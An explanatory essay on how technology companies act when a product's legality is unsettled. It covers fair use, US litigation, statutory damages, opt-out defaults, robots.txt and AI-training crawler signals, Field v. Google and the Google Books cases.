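# Acting before the law is settled: how technology companies have decided, and how AI developers should

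## What it means for the law to be unsettled, and what a company can do about it

Technology companies often finish a product before any court, legislature or regulator has firmly answered whether it is legal. Until one does, the product's legal status is unsettled. The company can launch anyway and leave its legality to later lawsuits or negotiations (proceed-then-litigate), or it can hold back, limit or delay the launch until more is known (a precautionary approach). Google launched first when it copied web pages and library books, and so did Uber when it sold rides from drivers without taxi licences. Geneticists in 1974 and AI laboratories in 2026 held back although no law required it. Social norms can be as unsettled as the law, and a practice that turns out to be legal may still anger the people whose books, faces or websites it uses.

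A company may have a product that is ready to launch but depends on copying other people's work, when its lawyers can argue the case either way and a final ruling is years off. If it launches, it risks damages large enough to end the business. If it waits, it may lose the market to a bolder rival, and the ruling will come no sooner, because courts mostly rule on things people have already done. ROSS Intelligence, an American start-up that trained a legal research tool on editorial notes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, chose to launch. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit Thomson Reuters had brought, and on 29 September 2026 it lost in the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, five years too late for the ruling to be of use to the business.

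### Four kinds of unsettled law

People often say in such cases that the law has fallen behind technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the phrase applied to railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and argued that it covers several different problems. She defines legal uncertainty narrowly, as the difficulty of working out the legal consequences of known conduct, which excludes the ordinary hazards of a trial, such as witnesses who disagree. The law is uncertain when lawyers don't come close to agreeing on the answer, or when strong arguments support more than one, and the degree of uncertainty can vary.

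Most often a general rule exists, but how it applies is unclear. Fair use, the US copyright rule that allows some copying without permission, is the main example in the disputes over search engines and AI. Bennett Moses describes an older example, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide whether a railway line was private property or a kind of public road. The disputes were over animals killed on the tracks. The court called the line a public thoroughfare in one case and took the opposite view in a later one, and the railway won both times.

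In other cases the rule is clear, but officials rarely enforce it or critics think it outdated, as with taxi licensing when Uber arrived. Favaretto Salvador (2026) treats this kind of obsolescence as a distinct form of legal failure caused by unanticipated change. Whether a rule is outdated depends on its purpose. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives the example of speed limits for self-driving cars. A limit set because human drivers react slowly may be unnecessary for a machine, but one set to save fuel still serves its purpose. A company that breaks a clear rule cannot plead ignorance of it, and is betting that enforcement will stay weak or that legislators will change the law.

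Sometimes no specific rule exists, as was the case for the scientists who learned to splice genes before 1974. But complete gaps in the law are rare, because general rules still apply. Bennett Moses retells a story from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Crootof and Ard make the same point with the inventor of the first "thingamabob", who still has to obey commercial law when selling it and is liable for hitting someone with it. Dickinson (2026) goes much further and argues that the general tools of the common law are powerful enough to govern new technology, while special statutes tend to be brittle and to protect established firms. That argument is strong where a new product injures a particular person who can sue, but much weaker where the harm is irreversible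 or spread thinly over everyone, because the common law mostly compensates people after the harm is done.

Finally, countries can answer the same legal question differently. Bennett Moses notes that railways and the internet both brought conflicting rules into contact. Patients also cross borders to avoid restrictions on fertility treatment and surrogacy. When a company serves the whole world from one website, the same action may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

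One product can raise several of these problems at once, and people then talk past each other. In Crootof and Ard's example, one person asks whether Uber drivers are employees under existing law, while another asks whether treating them as employees would be fair. They also ask who should decide, since a court can extend an old rule to a new technology but lacks a legislature's power to write a new one.

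### Fair use and its four factors

Fair use stays uncertain because Congress wanted it flexible. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, from standards, whose content a court supplies afterwards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards are harder to follow because people have to guess how a judge will apply them. Fair use is a standard. According to the legislative notes in WashU's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)*, Congress chose not to write exact rules because the variety of situations is endless and because it did not want to freeze a doctrine that judges had developed.

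The statute lists four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains as follows.

1. Purpose and character of the use. Courts are more likely to accept non-commercial and educational uses. They also favour "transformative" uses, which add something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and do not substitute for the original.
2. Nature of the copyrighted work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a news item or a technical article. It also counts against the user if the work is unpublished.
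3. Amount and substantiality of the portion used. Courts look at quality as well as quantity. Some have accepted the copying of a whole work, and some have rejected the copying of a small excerpt because it was the "heart" of the work.
4. Effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Courts consider whether the use takes sales from the original now, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

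No percentage or number of words is always safe to copy under these factors, and courts weigh them case by case. Technology companies usually copy entire works, so their defence tends to rest on purpose and market effect. Ross was weak on both, since it had trained a system to compete with the database that the notes came from.

A decision about one company may therefore have little bearing on the next. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) makes this point about two June 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which federal judges examined different uses of books on different evidence. In November 2026, after the Ross appeal, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) still described the general question as open.

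### How American courts reach an answer

A federal lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant. The two sides then collect evidence from each other. If the important facts are undisputed, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge may also decide part of the case this way and send the rest to trial, as a guide from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explains. Summary judgment suits copying cases well because the parties often agree on what the machine did and disagree only about whether the law permits it.

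The loser can appeal, but an appeals court's ruling binds only the lower federal courts in its own region. The court that ruled against Ross covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. Only Congress or the Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases, can give a firm national answer. Without one, companies rely on several appeals courts happening to agree.

Early in a case, the plaintiff may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something while the lawsuit continues. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, so the judge's decision often indicates how the case will end, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*. For a company that has already launched a product, this decision is the earliest useful signal about its legal position and the first point at which a court could order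 it to withdraw the product.

Lawsuits can take years to reach trial. The Congressional Research Service gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial in the year to June 2026, with more than 26% of civil cases pending for over three years. Very few cases get that far. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, of which 1,462, about 0.4%, ended at trial. These figures cover all kinds of civil disputes. A test case on new technology will often take longer than the median, and appeals add more time.

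Class actions and settlements also matter a great deal for technology companies. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes a lawsuit worthwhile when each person's loss is too small to justify one. The parties to a lawsuit may settle at any point, and many do. A settlement ends the dispute without setting a precedent, so the next company to do the same thing has no ruling to rely on. A defendant may pay to avoid a ruling that its whole business is unlawful, and a copyright owner may accept less money to avoid a ruling that the copying was fair. The size of a settlement is some evidence of how the parties rated their chances, but it also depends on the cost of continuing the lawsuit and the sums at risk.

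### What losing can cost

The sums at risk in copyright cases can be very large because owners can claim statutory damages, which the law sets per infringed work, without proving any actual loss. The statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, sets the ordinary range at $750 to $30,000 per work. The court may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing.

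Statutory damages are counted per work, however many copies are made, so the total grows with the size of the collection. A company that unlawfully copied one million eligible works would face between $750 million and $30 billion at the ordinary rates. To qualify, owners generally have to register a work before the infringement begins. Those who register too late can get only an injunction, their actual damages and the infringer's profits from the work, according to the legislative notes in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2011).

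An honest belief in fair use gives a commercial company only limited protection. Courts must cancel statutory damages for non-profit schools, libraries and archives that reasonably believed their copying was fair, and for public broadcasters in certain cases. The statute has no such provision for commercial companies. The belief can help a company argue that it did not infringe wilfully, but if it loses on fair use, it will normally still owe at least $750 per work.

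Awards within the range are hard to predict. Sprigman (2024) found that the most common award was the $750 minimum and that more than half were below $6,000 per work. Yet nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000, and $150,000 was among the five most common amounts. Samuelson and Wheatland criticise the scheme as arbitrary and often excessive, and call the United States an outlier among copyright systems for letting plaintiffs choose such awards. Past awards are not a reliable guide to how a judge or jury would treat a million works at once, and that uncertainty alone pushes defendants towards settling.

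### Six possible responses

A company that does not know whether its product is lawful has roughly six options, and it can combine them.

| Response | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead openly | Use without consent now; possible damages and an injunction later | Affected people first, then the company |
| Go ahead in secret | Affected people cannot object; heavier penalties and lost trust on discovery | Affected people, then the company |
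| Buy a licence | Fees, perhaps for something the law would have allowed free | The company and its customers |
| Ask a court for a declaratory judgment | Legal fees, years of delay, the risk of an adverse ruling | The company and the party it sues |
| Release in stages | Slower growth; faults reach a small group first | The company and its early users |
| Wait | Lost sales, a lead for rivals, benefits that arrive late | The company and its would-be customers |

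Going ahead openly has an advantage apart from the strength of the company's legal case. Crootof and Ard point out that rules lose force once a design has stabilised and people have built on it. By the time a judge rules, the product may have millions of users, and a ban will look far more drastic than it would have on launch day. Google had scanned more than twenty million books by the time the courts decided its case, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*. Openness also starts the time limit for lawsuits, since an owner has three years to sue from the date a copyright claim accrues, although each new act of copying can give rise to a new claim.

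Secrecy delays a legal challenge but makes losing more expensive, because concealment can be evidence that a company knew it was in the wrong. In one situation, where the infringer knowingly gave false contact details when registering a domain name used for the infringement, the statute requires courts to presume that the infringement was wilful unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

A company usually cannot get a court to rule on its plan before it acts. US courts can issue declaratory judgments, which state the parties' rights without awarding damages or issuing an injunction, as the encyclopedia entry *Declaratory Judgment* explains. But they may not give advisory opinions. There must be an actual controversy with a real opponent, and a company that has only a plan will usually have no one to sue. The Copyright Office also does not give legal advice on whether a particular use is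 fair.

A company can sometimes buy a licence and test the law at the same time, which protects both sides while they wait for a ruling. The drug company MedImmune did this with a Genentech patent that it thought invalid. The product at stake made up eighty percent of MedImmune's sales, and selling it without a licence meant risking treble damages and an injunction, so MedImmune paid the royalties under protest and sued for a declaratory judgment (Gibson Dunn, 2007). Two courts dismissed the suit on the ground that a licensee must first end or break its licence (Stanford CIS, 2007). In January 2007 the Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. This method works only if the rights holder is willing to sell a licence, and it becomes unwieldy when there are a million separate owners.

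### Opt-out and opt-in defaults

When a product affects very many people, a company also has to choose a default for those who have said nothing. Under an opt-out default, a use goes ahead unless the affected person objects, so authors or website owners have to discover the use, find the opt-out procedure and complete it. Under an opt-in default, the use goes ahead only if that person has agreed, so the company has to find them and persuade them.

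Crootof and Ard describe the same shift of burden in regulation. When lawmakers permit a technology until someone shows that it causes harm, the burden of proof falls on the people at risk, who are often numerous, scattered and badly organised compared with the industry. Public-health experts recognised the danger of lead in petrol in the 1920s, but lobbyists delayed regulation for more than fifty years. Under a precautionary regime the developer carries the burden. A drug company, for example, must produce evidence of safety before it may sell a new medicine.

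American law already uses opt-out defaults. Online services that store copies for their users can avoid liability if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material after proper notice. Class actions for damages also include every member who does not opt out. For AI training, the Copyright Office discussed an opt-out regime in 2025 as one possible statutory approach, alongside compulsory and collective licences, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*.

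The best argument for an opt-out is that when a service draws on millions of works, many with owners nobody can trace, asking each owner may cost more than the use is worth. Most of them might not have minded anyway. But silence is weak evidence of consent, particularly from people who have never heard of the service, and an objection may come after the copying has already caused harm. Whether an opt-out is justified depends largely on how easily owners can refuse and whether the company honours their refusals.

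## Search engines that copied the web: Field v. Google

Since the 1990s, search engines have worked on an opt-out basis, copying any public page they can reach unless the site's owner has signalled that they should not. In 1998 Google also began offering the public its stored copies of these pages, though no American court had ruled on whether that was lawful. The first lawsuit against Google over the stored copies came in 2004, and in January 2006 Google won on every ground it raised.

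### How a search engine copies a page

1. **Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and requests each page from the server that hosts it, much as a browser does. The server sends back the page's code, so the search engine now holds a copy.
2. **Indexing.** Software analyses that copy and records which words appear on which pages. The engine can then answer a query without rereading the web. It also shows a short extract, or "snippet", under each result.
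3. **Caching.** Google kept the page's code in a temporary store, the cache, for about 14 to 20 days. Many results carried a small link marked "Cached", and a person who clicked it received Google's stored copy instead of the live page. Each click made one more copy, on that person's computer.

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce and distribute their works, so each copy needs permission or a legal exception. A search engine must copy pages to search them, and with billions of pages online it cannot ask every owner for permission. The cached link was the part of the system most open to a copyright claim because it showed strangers the whole page. It also let people read a page whose server had failed, see what an owner had changed, or find their search terms highlighted in a long text.

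### Two ways to refuse

A site owner who objected had two main signals. The older one is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website that names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the paths they should not fetch. The lines `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` ask every crawler to stay out of the whole site. The other signal is the no-archive tag, an instruction in the code of a single page that removed the cached link but left the page in the search results. An owner could add it in seconds and could address it to Google alone.

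Refusing through robots.txt cost an owner the visitors that search would have brought, while the no-archive tag cost almost nothing.

No legislature created either signal. Martijn Koster devised robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records a consensus reached on a mailing list on 30 June 1994 between most robot authors and other interested people. No standards body backed the agreement, which was "not enforced by anybody". Days later, Koster's *ANNOUNCE* (1994) reported that most robots in operation already used the file or had promised to. Few people ran crawlers then, and both they and site owners gained from cooperating, which probably explains why the custom spread so fast. Lawyers at Proskauer suggest that lawsuits over crawling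 were rare because most site owners wanted search engines to find their sites.

The custom took 28 years to become a formal internet standard. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published *RFC 9309*, which Koster, Illyes and colleagues had drafted. *RFC 9309* still treats the file as a request, not a form of access control.

### A lawsuit made to order

The main American ruling on cached pages is *Field v. Google Inc.* (2006), from the federal district court in Nevada. Blake Field, an author and member of the Nevada bar, wrote 51 works over three days in January 2004. He registered the copyright in each one separately on 16 January, which let him seek statutory damages. Later that month he posted them all on his website, free to read.

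Field knew that Google showed cached links by default and that the no-archive tag would stop it. He left the tag off and wrote a robots.txt file that allowed all crawlers. Google's crawler, Googlebot, visited his site, the cached links appeared, and somebody clicked on the link for each work. In April Field sued over one piece, *Good Tea*, and in May he added the other fifty. He asked for an injunction and $50,000 per work, $2.55 million in all, a rate available only if he proved wilful infringement. The court found that he had set out to "manufacture a claim" in the hope of making money from Google's standard practice.

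Google learned of the complaint before Field served it. It removed the cached links to all his pages without being asked and wrote to tell him it did not want to show the links against his will.

### Why Google won

The parties agreed on nearly all the facts, so Judge Robert Jones decided the case on summary judgment.

Field sued only over the copy a user received after clicking the "Cached" link, not over the copy Googlebot made when it visited his site or the storage of that copy in the cache. Judge Jones held that direct infringement requires a deliberate, or volitional, act by the defendant, and that here the user acted while Google's computers responded automatically. One can object that Google had designed the system and put the link there. Jones then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Google had infringed, and considered whether it had a defence.

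**Implied licence.** A copyright owner can give permission through conduct. Field knew how Google would use his pages, that he could prevent it with a tag, and that Google would take a missing tag as permission. Judge Jones treated his choice to leave out the tag as a licence.

**Estoppel** stops people from suing over conduct they encouraged. Google had to prove that Field knew what it was doing, that he meant Google to rely on his silence or gave it reason to, that Google did not know his real wishes, and that relying on his silence harmed it. Jones identified the lawsuit itself as the harm, which seems weak because any defendant could claim the same harm.

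On fair use, Jones found the purpose of the cached links transformative. They let people reach unavailable pages, compare versions and find their search terms, none of which Field's own site could offer. He relied on *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a 2003 appeal ruling that allowed a search engine to copy photographs to help people find them. Google also showed no advertising on cached pages, and it put a notice at the top with links to the original. The creative nature of the works counted slightly for Field. Copying whole pages counted for neither side, because a partial copy would not have served the purpose.

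On market effect, Field argued that he had lost the fee Google might have paid him. Jones answered that by this logic every fair use harms the owner, who could always have sold the right to it. He counted only markets that owners would normally develop, and nobody was selling licences for cached links. As further evidence, he noted that the owners of billions of pages, including Disney and ESPN, had left the links in place. Disney probably did so deliberately, but leaving the links is weaker evidence about a hobbyist who had never heard of the tag. Jones then added a fifth consideration, good faith, and contrasted Google's prompt removal of the links with Field's scheme.

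The caching safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects online services from damages for "intermediate and temporary" storage of other people's material, if they meet certain conditions. Field argued that Google's storage was not temporary. Jones rejected this argument, relying on an earlier appeal ruling that had accepted 14 days of storage by America Online. Google had raised the safe harbour defence only orally, at the hearing, and it defeated only Field's claim for money.

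### How far the ruling reaches

*Field* is one trial court's decision and binds no other judge. It also left undecided whether a search engine may copy a page in the first place, because Field had not challenged the first copy. His scheming made him an unattractive plaintiff, but it mattered much less than his knowledge of the opt-out. As McLaughlin (2008) pointed out in *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc*, implied licence depends on how the owner's conduct looked to the defendant, whatever the owner's motive. Implied licence and estoppel both rested on Field's admitted familiarity with the opt-out, so neither transfers easily to an owner who did not know that one existed.

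Gordon Roy Parker, a writer who represented himself, knew of the opt-out and said so in his complaint. He had already lost a case against Google over excerpts in its search results, and an appeals court had upheld that result in 2007. McLaughlin, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, read the appeal ruling as implicitly allowing a search engine to make a first copy for indexing. She then followed *Field* and held that Parker had licensed the cached copies displayed by Yahoo and Microsoft by staying silent.

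But a licence that nobody paid for can end when the owner objects, and filing a lawsuit may count as an objection. Parker claimed that both companies had kept showing his works after he sued. McLaughlin let that part of the claim proceed, because continued use over Parker's objection "might constitute direct infringement". Microsoft then asked the court for six declaratory judgments, partly to stop Parker from dropping the case and suing again elsewhere. Field had no such claim against Google, because it had quickly removed his pages.

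Copyright owners won in Belgium. Copiepresse, which manages rights for French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google over the headlines and extracts on Google News and over cached links, which let readers open articles that the papers had since moved into paid archives. A Brussels court ruled for the newspapers in February 2007, and the Brussels Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in May 2011. Google argued that the newspapers could have used the standard signals to opt out. The courts held that copyright requires permission beforehand, so an owner does not lose it by failing to object. Belgian law also has no general fair use defence, only a fixed list of exceptions. The newspapers were also selling access to articles that the cache showed for free, whereas Field had never earned anything from his works.

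Winning did not give the newspapers much leverage. In July 2011 Google dropped them from its search results altogether, then restored them within days after they protested. The two sides settled in December 2012.

### Robots.txt since AI crawlers arrived

Search engines sent visitors to the pages they copied. A company that trains an AI model on a page doesn't have to send it any, so many more owners now have a reason to refuse copying. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later 35.7% of the 1,000 largest websites were blocking it, up from 5% at launch. Rijo also cites an audit of 14,000 domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group. The group estimated that in the year to April 2024, owners used robots.txt to close off roughly 5% of the text in three major training collections and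 more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources.

These owners have objected, so a company that ignores them cannot plead implied licence or estoppel as Google did. It can still argue fair use, and the owner needs a law that makes the refusal enforceable. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI under the DMCA's ban on circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot and then reconfigured the crawler to bypass the file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025 and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Three days later Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim, because the file has no effect on a crawler unless the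 crawler's creator chooses to obey it.

The ruling is narrow. Goldman argues in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that it depends on the wording of one statute and leaves the main questions open, such as whether ignoring a robots.txt file can amount to trespass on a computer system. Goldman still expects the ruling to help scrapers. Goldman's search of a legal database found only 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. The ruling also leaves open how ignoring the file affects a fair use defence. On the reasoning in *Field*, a company that invited refusals and then ignored them should look worse than one that honoured them. But the Supreme Court has since doubted, in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), whether good faith matters to fair use.

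The custom also does not cover some crawlers. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI's explanation, that a user starts each request, closely resembles the volition argument that Google won with in 2006.

Robots.txt also cannot express what may be done with a page after it is crawled, because it was built to control crawling. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that a Google engineer had made this point in a video. Eight days later Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared signal that partly fills the gap. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt entry but puts a purpose, AI training, where a crawler's name would normally go, so one entry addresses every participating company. Microsoft will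 honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year, while the other two have given no date, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary.

The signal comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, that has no formal standing at the IETF. The IETF's working group has spent nearly two years on a broader vocabulary of preferences. Its draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), had reached an eighth numbered revision in September but was not yet a final standard. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that adoption by the four largest providers could make Kelley's version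 the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides. Cooper's main criticism is that it has no equivalent setting for search, although the companies behind it include the two that run almost the whole search market. Others object to stronger signals of any kind. Tori Noble argues in Techdirt that publishers and large companies are using the standards process to close off a web that journalists, researchers and archives need to be able to crawl.

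The new signal keeps the opt-out default, so a site owner who writes nothing has not refused. An earlier refusal can also lapse. Google stopped showing cached links in 2024, but Microsoft had also let owners use the no-archive tag to refuse AI uses. Microsoft will stop treating the tag as a refusal of AI uses on 1 March 2027, and owners who rely on it will lose their opt-out unless they notice and switch.

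## Google Books

In December 2004, Google announced that it would scan the collections of large libraries and make them searchable. It copied books still in copyright without asking their owners. Website owners can post a notice refusing search engine crawlers, but authors of printed books had no similar way to refuse. Authors and publishers sued. Google won the authors' case, which lasted until 2016, mainly because it let the public read so little of each book.

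### Scanning without asking, 2004 and 2005

Five libraries took part at first, according to Google (2004): Harvard, Stanford, the University of Michigan, Oxford and the New York Public Library. Google scanned each page, software converted the image into text, and an index recorded which words appeared in which books. A user who searched for a word got a list of the books that contained it. If a book's copyright had expired, Google showed the whole text. Otherwise it showed only a snippet, a few lines around the search term. Each library could download digital copies of the books it had lent.

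Libraries could join the project and limit their legal risk by offering only books whose copyright had expired. Oxford and the New York Public Library did this, while Michigan and Stanford also offered books still under copyright. Wyatt (2005), in *Google Library Database Is Delayed*, listed Harvard among the libraries that had agreed to offer everything. Harvard ended up supplying only out-of-copyright books because it worried about copyright claims and bad publicity, according to the economists Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*.

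*More on changes to Google Print* (Suber, 2005) noted that Google's original policy was to scan everything a library offered and remove a book from its index afterwards if the publisher asked. Publishers objected. In May 2005 an association of university presses sent Google sixteen detailed questions, and in June the Association of American Publishers asked for a six-month pause. On 11 August Google gave way in part. *Making books easier to find* (Smith, 2005) announced that any copyright holder could now tell Google which books not to scan, and that Google would scan no in-copyright books until November. A day later Smith, who managed the product, compared the policy to robots.txt, saying that Google would treat books as it treated websites, which it indexed by default unless they objected.

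The comparison with web crawling is weaker than it looks. Website owners put their own pages online and can tell every crawler to stay away with one file. An author whose book was in a Michigan library had not put it online, and to refuse, had to hear about the project, name each book to Google, and repeat the process for any other company that began scanning. Patricia Schroeder, who led the publishers' association, asked how an author was "even supposed to know" about the copying. Google also could not argue, as it soon would against Blake Field, that an author who knew of the opt-out and ignored it had given permission, so its defence had to rest on fair use.

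The Authors Guild, an organisation of published authors, and three writers sued Google on 20 September 2005 on behalf of all authors in the same position. A group of publishers sued in October. Google denied infringement, arguing that people who found a book through its search would still have to buy it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google sued by book publishers for freeloading*. In November, without waiting for a ruling, Google resumed scanning copyrighted books, beginning with library stacks that held mostly older and out-of-circulation titles, as InternetNews' *Google Back in Book Business* reported.

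### The settlement, 2008 to 2011

The two sides began to negotiate in the autumn of 2006, before any judge had considered fair use. On 28 October 2008 they filed a proposed settlement, and after hundreds of objections they filed an amended one in November 2009. It ran to 166 pages, and its main terms were these:

- Google would pay at least $45 million for past scanning, with a minimum of $60 for each book whose owner came forward.
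- It could go on scanning, and could sell subscriptions to the whole database, sell online access to single books and place advertisements on their pages. Owners would receive 63% of the revenue.
- It could show a book that was still in print only if the owner agreed. It could show and sell an out-of-print book unless the owner objected.
- Google would spend $34.5 million on notifying the class and setting up a Book Rights Registry, run by authors and publishers, which would look for owners and pass the money on.

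The $60 was less than a tenth of the $750 minimum that a court would normally award per registered work if Google lost. That suggests the authors' side doubted it would win, although the promise of future revenue also had value.

Readers stood to gain a great deal from the settlement. Most of the scanned books were out of print, and it would have opened them to people across the United States. The National Federation of the Blind supported it because it would have given people who cannot read print access to millions of books. Google (2008) also expected the Registry to help with "orphan works", which are books still in copyright whose rights holders nobody can find.

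On 22 March 2011, Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement. Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, accepted that most of the usual tests favoured approval, because the two sides had bargained at arm's length, the lawyers were experienced and the money was reasonable. He objected that the authors had sued over search and snippets, while the settlement would have let Google sell entire books. Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the company would not have tried to defend such sales in court.

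Chin was also troubled by how the settlement treated copyright owners who did not respond. Its supporters pointed out that every class action binds people who never respond. Chin replied that in other cases those people give up a claim for damages over something that has already happened, whereas here they would license Google to use their books in future. One letter to the court came from a Texan author whose grandfather had self-published a memoir, *Dust and Snow*, in 1988. The grandfather had since died, and the copyright had passed to his three daughters. Google would probably have failed to trace a publisher and treated the book as an orphan, although the family knew who owned it.

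The people negotiating also had little reason to look for such families, because every owner who failed to appear left one more book for Google to sell. Supporters answered that the Registry would search for owners, that the parties had sent more than 1.26 million notices in 36 languages, and that owners could withdraw their books at any time. Chin agreed that the notice was adequate. But some 6,800 class members had opted out, which he called an extremely high number, and many others, including people whose books Google had not yet scanned, would not know to come forward.

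The deal would also have given Google an advantage that rivals could not easily match. Its rights were non-exclusive, so owners could also license competitors, but competitors could not negotiate with owners nobody could find. Short of a new law, the only way to get the same licence would have been to copy millions of books without permission, attract a class action and settle it on similar terms. A lawyer for the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, told Chin that Google would be free to scan without risk of statutory liability for about 150 years, and that nobody else in the world would have the same right. Microsoft's lawyer said that competitors had gone through the "painstaking" and "costly" work of getting permission while Google took a shortcut. For anyone deciding whether to launch first, the most troubling part of the settlement is that it would have rewarded unlicensed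 copying and left the companies that had asked first without comparable access to the orphan books.

Chin thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan books. Congress had considered bills on the subject in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither. He urged the parties to try an opt-in settlement instead, but the authors never reached one. The publishers settled separately with Google in 2012, and the authors continued the lawsuit.

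The refusal limited public access to the scanned books. By 2019 Google had scanned more than 40 million books, but the public can generally see only snippets of library books that are still in copyright. An opt-in deal would not have released the orphan books either, because their owners could not be found to give permission.

### Why copying whole books was fair

Chin ruled on fair use on 14 November 2013, eight years after the authors sued, and gave Google summary judgment. In 2011 he had described Google's conduct as "wholesale, blatant copying". The two rulings are consistent, because the first concerned whether Google could sell the books and the second only whether it could search them and show snippets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the 2013 ruling on 16 October 2015. Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion, *Authors Guild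 v. Google, Inc* (2015). ARL, an association of research libraries, points out that Leval had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 article.

Leval first considered why Google had copied the books. It did so to tell people something about them, namely which of millions contain a given word. A related tool counted how often a word or phrase appeared in print over the centuries, so a historian could see when writers switched from "the United States are" to "the United States is". The same court had already accepted the search purpose in 2014, in a case against HathiTrust, a body that libraries had set up to pool the scans Google made for them. Unlike HathiTrust, a non-profit whose search showed no text from the books, Google showed snippets and operated for profit.

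Google's profit motive mattered little. Leval noted that news reports, book reviews and parodies are normally commercial too, and that Google ran no advertising on the book search and took no payment when a user followed a link to buy. A searcher who learns that a book mentions "Einstein" 39 times does not yet know whether the book is relevant, and a snippet might show that Einstein is the name of the author's cat. Leval concluded that snippets made the search more useful and so strengthened Google's argument about the purpose of its copying, unless they showed so much text that people could read them instead of the book.

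Google had to copy each book in full, since a search of half a book cannot establish that a word is absent. Leval therefore asked how much text reached the public, and here Google's design did most of the work:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, about three lines.
- A search showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same three.
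- Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, about 22% of the text.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines may be all the reader wants.

The authors' lawyers tested these limits by having researchers run word searches on the authors' books for weeks. The researchers never saw more than 16% of any text, and what they found was mostly scattered fragments. Leval added that a coherent block of 16% would "raise a very different question".

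In his 2015 ruling, Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but he required a significant effect on the market. Many of the lost sales would also involve material that copyright does not protect, such as facts. A student might find the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never buy the book. The authors also argued that Google had taken a market from them, and pointed to paid licences for digital books. Their examples included the settlement that Chin had rejected in 2011, partly because it was so broad. Leval replied that those licences covered reading substantial parts of a book, which Google did not offer, so they did not show that Google had taken a market.

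Leval took the risk of theft more seriously. If Google had unreasonably exposed the books to hackers, he wrote, that might have defeated the fair use defence even if Google meant no harm. But Google kept the scans on computers closed to the public internet and protected them as it protected its own secrets, and the authors' own security expert praised the system. The security of the libraries' copies was less certain. Libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million scans, and Stanford's contract appeared to allow sharing with outside institutions. Leval relied on a clause requiring Stanford to obey copyright law, and called the danger of misuse speculative. He left authors free to sue a library that misused its copies.

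Leval repeatedly limited the ruling to snippet view as Google then ran it. If Google had opened the scans to readers, he wrote, the authors' claim "would be strong". Google had aimed at a limited product from the beginning. In December 2004, its website described the service as a way to discover books, "not read them from start to finish". Although a company cannot change the law before a launch, it can decide how much of the copied work its users will see.

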